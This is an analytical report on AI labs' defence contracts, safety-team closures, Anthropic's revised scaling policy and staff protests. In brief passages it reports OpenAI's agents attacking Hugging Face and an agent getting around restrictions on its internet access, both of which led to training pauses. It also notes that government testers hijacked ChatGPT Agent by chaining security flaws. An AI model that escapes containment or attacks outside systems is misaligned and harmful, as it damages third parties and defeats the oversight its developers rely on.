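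TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models. Like Meta with Llama, Nvidia would have little power to stop a use even if it had kept the right to object. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computing systems that run other companies' models. A limit in a developer's contract could therefore depend on a cloud provider that has made no similar promise.

### Does taking part give a lab influence?

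One argument for signing is that it lets a lab improve the contract's terms and advise on how the military uses its models, influence the lab would lose by refusing. OpenAI's amendment is the best evidence for this. Within days of signing, the company got the contract changed to limit the use of purchased data and exclude intelligence agencies. Laperruque, a critic of the deal, called the exclusion meaningful.

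Public pressure also helped OpenAI win these changes. Tillipman attributed the amendment to a backlash that included a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. OpenAI had more leverage because the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic and needed another advanced model. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. Emil Michael said it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having more suppliers makes each lab easier to replace, which reduces its power to ask for changes.

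OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms as OpenAI and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. The dispute continued, and Google's reported terms two months later were weaker than OpenAI's. Google may never have asked for the same protections, so its weaker terms do not prove that the Pentagon refused them.

Former Google researchers give the strongest evidence against the argument. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months urging the company to insist on firm limits and resigned in June after it signed its Pentagon deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he argued that if concerned employees could not win one binding provision in such a clear case, it was hard to see when they would. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in October, said Google seemed to have no veto and only limited knowledge of how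 the Pentagon used its models.

Their account shows that staff had little influence over Google's decision to sign. It is weaker evidence about Google's influence over the Pentagon, because Google has not said what its negotiators asked for. Turner accepted that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might have prevented something worse, but he thought the final terms were close to the worst he could have imagined.

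The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits for more than a year, until Hegseth decided that all contracts must allow any lawful use.

A lab may have more success with technical advice. Altman told OpenAI staff that the Pentagon would listen to their expertise, but added, "You do not get to make operational decisions." If tests showed that a model often mistook ambulances for military trucks, OpenAI's engineers might persuade commanders not to use it for targeting, even though no clause forbids that use. They would be much less likely to stop a system that worked well but served a purpose they thought wrong.

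A lab that has signed a classified contract can still turn down other projects. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google had dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm programme. The withdrawal became public on the day Google confirmed its classified deal. Withdrawing kept Google's engineers out of that programme, but it did not restrict what the Pentagon could do with the models it received under the deal.

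## Has defence work weakened safety teams and safety frameworks?

There is no good public evidence that defence work led a lab to close a safety team or loosen its frontier safety framework. OpenAI has broken up four safety-related teams since 2024, and Anthropic has dropped its best-known safety pledge, but the people involved mostly gave other reasons. Critics have a better case that militaries are adopting language models with less proof of safety than they require for other equipment.

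### OpenAI's closed teams

The table sets the end of each team beside OpenAI's closest dealings with the military.

| Team | Its job | When OpenAI closed it | Closest defence event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI smarter than people | May 2024 | Microsoft announced GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud the same month |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | October 2024 | Anduril partnership, six weeks later |
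| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Early 2026 | Classified agreement, 27 February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Examining models for catastrophic risks | August 2026 | Classified agreement, signed in February |

OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams before it announced the Anduril deal. It was already doing some defence work when it closed them, having dropped its ban on military uses and started working with DARPA. But that work was small in scale, and the people who left complained about other things.

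OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both team leaders resigned in May 2024. One, Jan Leike, wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not mention military work. OpenAI had no large defence customer in the spring of 2024, though such a customer could in theory compete with researchers for computing power.

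Where people went next is also evidence against the idea that they left over military work. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025), John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Someone leaving OpenAI to avoid national security work would probably not have chosen Anthropic, which had publicly opened Claude to selected intelligence agencies about two months before Schulman's move.

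Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness work at OpenAI, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would close. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. OpenAI published its case for national security work the next day, the same day the White House issued its memorandum on the subject. The memorandum probably explains the timing better than Brundage's departure does.

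In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams in recent weeks. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch, whose article *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted the company's description of the team's work as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Platformer described the team's role more modestly, as promoting the company's mission. If Platformer was right, OpenAI lost an internal advocate but no capacity to test models. Both reports appeared before OpenAI signed its classified agreement, so neither could have covered a link between the agreement and the team's closure, and no evidence of one has emerged since.

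The Preparedness team mattered more because it examined models for the dangers that OpenAI's safety framework covers, such as help with biological weapons. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was dividing the team's duties among existing departments. Dylan Scandinaro had led the team only since February. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) linked worries about weaker oversight to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July, preparations for a stock market listing, and senior staff departures.

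Spreading the work out could help if it puts risk specialists beside the engineers who build the models. It could also leave nobody with both the duty to find a danger and the authority to delay a release. OpenAI closed this team while the company held significant defence agreements, so military influence is more plausible in this case than in 2024. But a stock market listing that could raise tens of billions of dollars gives OpenAI a much stronger reason to reorganise than any Pentagon contract.

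Other changes at OpenAI fit the commercial explanation. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business. In April 2025, four months after the Anduril announcement, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception depends on what rivals do, not on who the customer is.

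### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explained that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet them. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that this meant Anthropic would stop building its tools if it thought they had outgrown its ability to control them.

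Anthropic removed that general promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic said it could not commit to the second group unilaterally. Protection against state-backed theft of its most dangerous future models, for example, is now mostly a recommendation for the industry.

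Anthropic still promises to delay, but in narrower circumstances. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk but Anthropic has not yet done the same. Neither condition is met if Anthropic is level with a competitor that has not contained the risk.

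In return, the company committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and setting public goals for its safety work, against which it will grade its own progress. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks from other companies' models, its board and its oversight trust must approve the report. The new framework requires more disclosure but restrains the company less. Under the old policy, an outsider could say that a threshold had been crossed and that Anthropic therefore had to stop, but now the outsider can mostly demand a better explanation.

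Anthropic's main argument was that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN report carried by CP24, added that the company thought its old policy was out of step with Washington's hostility to regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

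Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect models against state-backed attackers by then without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. He also worried that if the company had to stop whenever a model crossed a threshold, staff would feel pressure to conclude that none had.

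This is a real problem, but Anthropic could have dealt with it without weakening the consequence, for example by giving the decision to an outside body with less to lose. Karnofsky credited the old policy with pushing the company to build strong defences against people who try to trick Claude into helping with weapons. He thought ambitious but achievable goals would work as well in future. That is uncertain, because the embarrassment of missing a public goal is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training and losing ground to rivals.

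Readers of Karnofsky's post disputed whether the change broke a promise. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had chosen careers partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always been meant to evolve and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The critics' complaint was about trust in the company's commitments generally, and would apply even if Anthropic had never sold anything to the military.

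### Did the Pentagon influence the change?

Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* said the two stories were arguably chilling when taken together. CNN said it was not clear that they were related. An unnamed source cited by Firstpost denied that the timing had anything to do with the Pentagon, though an anonymous denial is weak evidence.

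The history of the rewrite is better evidence. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main task, and he wrote that he had been pushing for this change for about a year. He had also shown people previews for private comment. Staff had taken time to check with the responsible teams whether each safety goal published alongside the policy was achievable. Nobody could have done all this in the hours after Hegseth's meeting. If Karnofsky's dates are right, the work also began months before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025.

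Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral. But enough people saw the drafts that publishing a false history would be risky.

Pentagon pressure is also a poor explanation for the substance of the change. The dispute was over what customers could do with Claude, while the pause pledge governed only when Anthropic could train and release new models. Hegseth had not publicly asked Anthropic to drop the pledge, and two days after it did, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand.

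A subtler influence is possible. The Pentagon was complaining that it could not rely on a supplier with its own moral limits, and it could make the same complaint about a lab that might stop improving its models for years. Anthropic might have wanted to remove that worry, or its executives might have chosen the date with the dispute in mind. The company also admitted that the political climate affected its thinking, and the Pentagon was part of the administration that shaped that climate. But any influence from that climate would have come from Washington's general attitude to AI regulation, which affected labs with or without defence contracts.

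Drafts and internal messages could settle whether the dispute was linked to the removal of the pause pledge. A link would look likely if the pledge was in a December 2025 draft but missing from drafts written after Hegseth's order of 9 January, or if executives told the board that the change would help the negotiations. A message moving the publication date because of the dispute would show only that the dispute affected the timing. No such drafts or messages have become public.

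Anthropic's later conduct is further, though weak, evidence that competition was the main reason it dropped the pledge. After losing its Pentagon contracts, Anthropic had less reason to keep any change it had made to please the Pentagon. Yet it described its April 2026 edits to the policy as minor clarifications, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, kept both the separate recommendations for industry and the commitments that depend on competitors. The evidence is weak because Anthropic was also fighting the blacklist in court and may have hoped to win the business back. The Pentagon probably had no part in the decision to drop the pledge, though it may have affected the day on which Anthropic announced it.

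### Are military users accepting less proof?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that a defence contract can lower safety standards even if the lab's safety framework stays the same. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering to describe much weaker methods, and that the supposed race with China gives the military a reason to accept those methods.

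Under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers start from a system's intended use and list the hazards. For a counter-drone system, one hazard would be firing on a crewed aircraft. They then use a table to rate each hazard by how bad the result would be and how often it might happen. They try to design the hazard out, perhaps by blocking fire on any aircraft that sends a civilian identification signal. If that is impossible, they add safeguards, warnings and training. Finally, they test whether these measures work, and an official must formally accept any remaining risk, with greater risks requiring a more senior official.

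Other safety-critical industries also set numerical targets. Khlaaf and West gave the example of safety integrity levels, which rate how often a protective function may fail when someone needs it. The lowest level allows failure between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, and the highest allows it at most once in 10,000. A model meant to stop a counter-drone crew from firing on crewed aircraft would fall in the lowest level if it missed one such aircraft in fifty, a failure rate of 2 per cent. Engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence, by testing alone, that a model met the highest level.

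The tests in frontier safety frameworks might check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether testers can provoke harmful answers. They cannot show how often the model will mistake a helicopter for a drone in bad weather. Khlaaf and West compared using general benchmarks to certifying a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it would fly. They also objected to how labs use the term "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They said Google DeepMind's framework instead treated safety cases as a source of targets and a way of reducing risk, which confuses setting a standard with proving that a system meets it.

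Khlaaf and West also objected to letting companies choose the standard. They drew on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Neither the labs nor any elected body has published a comparable figure for military AI.

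They cited Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate these models, as evidence that the Pentagon had already adopted the weaker approach. They said the task force tested general capabilities instead of building on established safety methods. The Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cited the Navy's chief information officer, who had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operational use.

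A later decision fits their prediction. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic testing of weapons to cut its staff by roughly half, to 46. This left fewer people to check AI systems and everything else the office oversees, though AI was not the reason for the cut.

The argument does not show that military contracts weakened the labs' frameworks. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, more than a year before its Palantir deal, was already about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It was mostly the labs that influenced the Pentagon, by bringing their own idea of safety testing to a customer that had stricter methods available. The Pentagon has not formally abandoned those methods, though the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 cover autonomous weapons and not software that only ranks targets for an officer.

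Many military uses do not need such demanding proof. A model that drafts supply orders can be wrong one time in fifty without killing anyone, provided that somebody checks the orders. For dangerous uses, the disagreement is largely about whether to compare a model with a fixed standard or with the people it assists. If tired operators misidentify one aircraft in twenty and a model misidentifies one in fifty, a fixed standard could rule out a tool that saves lives. Khlaaf and West rejected human performance as a benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection has merit in air defence because ten copies of one model might make the same mistake on the same day, which operators at ten bases are unlikely to do.

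The labs' published tests cannot justify putting a model into a weapons system. It is harder to know whether the military is fielding dangerous systems with too little proof of safety, because it classifies much of the testing. The wider danger, that lower military standards will spread to civilian systems such as power grids, is still a prediction.

### What Claude Gov refuses less often

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at understanding defence documents, important languages and cybersecurity data. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could work in top-secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

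An ordinary Claude model has good reason to be wary of a document marked "SECRET", because the person who uploaded it may have stolen it. But an intelligence analyst with a clearance reads such documents as part of her job, and a model that refused to summarise them would be useless to her. Training a model not to refuse these requests corrects a mistake for these users. It does not imply that the model will also explain how to make nerve gas, and Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models.

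Two concerns remain. First, training a model to refuse less in one area may make it more compliant in others, and only tests of the finished model could rule that out. Second, the safeguards around the model may be weaker. In October 2024, about three weeks before announcing the Palantir partnership, Anthropic revised its framework so that it could give sufficiently trusted users some of its more capable models without safeguards that had passed intensive attack testing. It would rely on access controls and monitoring instead. The change also covered Anthropic's own staff and safety testers, and the company's summary of it does not mention the military. But government agencies are obvious candidates for trusted users, and Anthropic cannot read Claude Gov's monitoring scores, so if it relied on this provision for the Pentagon, it would depend on the Pentagon to monitor its own use.

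Anthropic's risk reports might not cover Claude Gov, which is available only to cleared officials. Version 3.0 of the company's safety framework requires the reports to cover publicly deployed models and some that Anthropic uses internally, and Claude Gov does not clearly fit either category. Anthropic may include it voluntarily. The framework also requires a senior company official to review major contracts for consistency with it, which could catch a risky government deal before Anthropic signed it.

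When OpenAI announced its classified agreement, it said it was not giving the Pentagon models with their guardrails off. Google reportedly has to adjust its filters at the government's request. This is more worrying than either company's description of its models, because the government could ask for changes after Google had finished its tests.

### Safety work with government agencies

Work with national security agencies has also made some models safer. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, built a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. The company could not easily have built it alone, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question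 is secret.

The classifier protects the public from people who might misuse Claude, but it does not limit what the military does. The NNSA is part of the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon, and it began testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024, before the Palantir deal. The project is good evidence that a lab can benefit from government expertise, but not that it must sell models to the Pentagon to get that expertise.

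Joint testing with other government bodies gives similar evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a testing institute in the Department of Commerce examine their models. In 2025 its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. They could take control of the agent about half the time by combining these flaws with another attack. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Military users would benefit from that fix as much as anyone else, and the Pentagon has taken part in a government testing task force that the institute leads. But the testing agreements came before the Anduril deal and the Pentagon's large awards, and did not depend on either.

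OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that a lab with defence contracts can still put safety ahead of speed. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to Axios and OpenAI. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, within days of the news that it was breaking up the Preparedness team. The number of safety teams is evidently a poor predictor of what a company will do in an emergency.

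In September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Both pauses followed failures to contain the company's own agents during training or testing. Military use did not prompt either pause, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to stop or continue. A pause would be a harder test if it deprived the military of a model it relied on, because OpenAI would then have to choose between following its own safety judgment and satisfying a customer that had already blacklisted one supplier for being unreliable.

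## What have staff protests achieved?

Staff protests led Google to leave one military contract, Project Maven, in 2018. No later protest at a frontier AI lab is known to have stopped a deal, though some had smaller effects.

| Campaign | Size | Main demand | Management's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Thousands of signers, several resignations | Leave the project | Did not renew the contract | Google left, and the Pentagon kept Maven |
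| Project Nimbus sit-ins, Google, April 2024 | Protests at two offices | Drop a contract with Israel | Fired 28 people, or about 50 by the workers' count | The contract continued |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Nearly 200 signers, about 5% of staff | Cut off military users | Pointed to existing rules | Google met no demand within three months |
| Letter backing Anthropic, February 2026 | Hundreds of OpenAI and Google staff | Support Anthropic's refusal | OpenAI criticised the blacklisting but signed its own deal | OpenAI amended its contract days later |
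| Court brief backing Anthropic, March 2026 | 18 signers from Google DeepMind, plus staff of other labs | Side with Anthropic in court | Google filed no brief | Pentagon officials grew warier of Google |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | More than 600 signers | Refuse all classified work | No immediate reply | Google signed the same day |
| Union drive, DeepMind in London, from May 2026 | Would represent at least 1,000 staff | End military use by Israel and the US | Declined voluntary recognition | Unresolved in early December |

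### What Google's staff won in 2018

Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to improve drone targeting. According to News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, after which Google declined to renew the contract. The protest also led Google to adopt its AI Principles, which included a pledge on weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner credits those principles with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Google said at the time that it also lacked some of the certifications the work required.

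The Pentagon continued Maven. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* noted reports that the military had used it for targeting in the Iran war. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The protest therefore kept Google's engineers out of the programme for some years, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology.

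### Sit-ins, letters and a court brief

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins against the contract in New York and Sunnyvale, California. HR NEWS reported that Google fired about 28 people that week and more over the following days. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid counted about 50 dismissals. Google said everyone it fired had directly taken part in disruption inside its buildings, but some of the workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the occupied offices. They filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, and there is no public report of an outcome.

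The dismissals may have discouraged other employees from protesting, but they also publicised the cause. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, first learned about Nimbus from the dismissals and later helped to organise protests there.

A month after the sit-ins, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed their letter against military contracts. According to TIME, they asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether militaries and arms makers used Google's cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such access in future. Lila Ibrahim replied for management that DeepMind would not build weapons, and added that Google's terms legally bound its cloud customers. Her reply was mainly about what DeepMind designed, so it largely missed the signers' concern about what Google's cloud business sold. One employee had already told TIME that military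 sales were not "really our decision any more".

The protests of early 2026 grew out of the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic. In late February, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal and opposing its designation as a supply-chain risk. The letter did not change the Pentagon's position, and OpenAI announced its own classified agreement the same week. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Altman and other executives then spent a weekend answering critics on X, apparently in part to calm their own staff. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly dismissed the contract's extra restrictions as "window dressing".

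The amendment that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to days later is the most likely example of a change won by staff since 2018. But it also followed the user boycott, during which Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, so OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to act even if no employees had complained.

In March, AI professionals, including OpenAI and Google staff, signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Turner, who recruited 8 of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind, wrote that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had organised it. The most prominent signer was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The signers told the court that, as experts, they considered Anthropic's technical and policy concerns legitimate. Microsoft filed its own brief. Turner had urged Google's lawyers to file one too, but the company did not. The judge in California blocked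 the government's measures on 26 March, but there is no public evidence that the staff brief influenced her.

The brief did affect how some officials saw Google. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March, based on unnamed sources, that some at the Pentagon hesitated to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven. The employees' signatures added to these officials' fear that Google might back out again. Protest can therefore make a negotiation harder. It may also have worked against the protesters, since a customer that fears losing a supplier has more reason to insist on a contract without a supplier veto.

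On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). The signatories argued that on classified networks harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Google signed its agreement the same day. The press had reported on the negotiations earlier in the month, so the letter probably arrived after management had decided.

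The demand was also very broad. A ban on all classified work would have stopped Google from translating secret documents or protecting secret networks from hackers, as well as from supporting the uses the signers feared most. Turner signed the letter, although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

News Ghana reported that about two-fifths of the first 560 signers worked at DeepMind. That is roughly 225 people, only slightly more than signed the lab's own staff letter two years earlier, when Google had no classified agreement with the Pentagon. Open opposition at DeepMind seems to have stayed at a few hundred people, though others may have agreed but been afraid to sign.

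### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's essay gives an unusually detailed account of an internal campaign, but it is one participant's version. He could not see what executives said to each other, and he withheld most of what he and Dean discussed when they met.

Turner began in January 2026, after federal officers killed two people. His original aim was to get Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. He reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that it could not easily replace a few stars. So he focused on Dean, who co-led the Gemini project and had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Pichai would have to listen if Dean threatened to leave.

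On 26 February, two days after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel calling on the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he approached those colleagues privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division had signed a petition to Dean. Several senior employees also signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

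Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, citing the company's government contracts and exposure to antitrust cases, but as far as he could tell he persuaded none of them. At lunch with Dean on 17 March, he proposed that Dean lead a new body to review contracts. Dean did not take up the idea.

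On 1 April Turner sent his plan to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions and got no reply. He learned from a Signal group that Google had signed, and left the company in June.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he expects such a threat would have won at least some binding limits in the contract. This inference is weak, because Dean may have made the threat and Pichai could have considered a fight with the government more dangerous than losing him. Dean left in August to found a start-up, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner praised him for leaving but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon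 deal.

Google says the agreement is a responsible way to support national security. By Turner's account, Hassabis told staff that the company's principles had not changed, that it still asked whether benefits substantially outweighed harms, and that it had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Turner replied that Google cannot weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about. He conceded that Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm programme showed that its ethics review can sometimes stop a project. That review works best when Google knows what a project is for, and Google is much less likely to know this under a general contract for classified use.

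### The framework Turner proposed

Turner later published a general version of his 25-page plan as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The first of its two limits is that a company's AI may not help select and attack targets unless an identifiable person independently judges each attack. A system fails this test if it proposes targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, so an officer who approved 300 targets at ten seconds each would not count as a safeguard. Automated defences against incoming missiles are exempt.

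The second limit, on surveillance, bars the military and police from using the AI to profile people from bulk data unless they already have specific reasons to investigate each person. It covers data bought from commercial brokers and protects foreigners as well as Americans, though with wider exceptions in war zones.

Work related to either limit would have to run in a cloud where the company could monitor and suspend it. A company would have to remove its models' general abilities to choose targets or build profiles before supplying them for closed military networks.

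A seven-person review body would check contracts, normally within ten working days. Four members would come from AI research and two from the government sales side, and the seventh would be an independent expert from outside both groups. The body would not be able to block a deal, but a yearly report to all AI staff would record any case where the chief executive overruled it. Management would have to give staff 30 days' notice before changing the body's powers.

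This plan would require little change inside Google, since executives would keep the final decision and risk mainly embarrassment. The Pentagon would have to do much more, sharing its legal analysis and accepting a neutral auditor. Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have refused, and said Google could then have walked away. Google would still have had to choose between signing and walking away, but the plan would have made it harder to sign quietly.

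### The union drive in London

In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. The voters already belonged to the union, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. According to Computer Weekly, the organisers wanted Google to end Israeli and US military use of its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

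Google DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The meetings left staff feeling that management was not taking them seriously. On 12 November, the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The company replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to opponents of the union as well as supporters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that staff would vote soon but gave no date.

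Winning the ballot might not give staff much say over contracts. Steinhorn reported that management argues the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also noted that British law limits unions' influence to issues like working conditions. The organisers might reasonably argue that a right to refuse certain projects is a working condition, because it concerns an employee's daily work, but it would be much harder to argue this for a ban on selling Gemini to the Pentagon.

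The organisers' strongest threat is to stop work. One DeepMind employee told The National that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). So far they have only discussed it, but a strike by a few hundred researchers could do real damage if they included people Google could not replace.

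### Staff who support defence work

Only staff who object sign the petitions. Liguori, who opposes the work, told The Intercept that many of her DeepMind colleagues accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. HR NEWS, drawing on that interview, reported that she saw broad agreement in the lab on limiting autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but much more debate about military use in general. If she is right, more staff would support a demand for those two limits than a demand to refuse all classified work.

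Some OpenAI staff supported the Anduril deal in 2024, and others defended the Pentagon agreement in March 2026. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, told a critic that Anthropic had expected too much of contract wording, because the Pentagon would always have some power to interpret it. Katrina Mulligan argued that the agreement's filters and expert staff gave better protection than a usage policy alone. Altman said elected officials should have more power over such decisions than company executives.

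Barak and Mulligan's remarks show that some people who work on safety support defence contracts because they think taking part makes military AI safer. Kahn described the two as speaking for the company in a public question session, so their remarks are not evidence of how common these views are among OpenAI's staff.

### Why did Google withdraw in 2018 but not in 2026?

The 2018 protest at Google drew thousands of signers, compared with about 600 in 2026. Google's situation was also different in 2026.

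The size of the contract explains little about whether staff protests succeed. Google was willing to give up its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, and it has not said what its classified agreement is worth.

A weaker labour market is only a partial explanation. Top researchers still had plenty of bargaining power, and Axios reported that several, including a co-leader of Gemini, had left Google for competing labs. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that losing staff was a major concern for management and that the lab had not had layoffs in years. Ordinary engineers elsewhere in the industry had less security. Employees who objected to military work also had few alternatives, because OpenAI and xAI supplied the Pentagon too and even Anthropic accepted most military uses. A threat to leave over Pentagon work was therefore less credible than a threat to leave for better pay.

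The product had also changed. Maven was a separate project, so employees could object to it without objecting to the rest of Google's work. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted access to Gemini, which Google was building anyway for its ordinary customers. Staff could no longer refuse to work for the military without also refusing to work on Google's main AI product, which is why DeepMind's organisers talk about research strikes.

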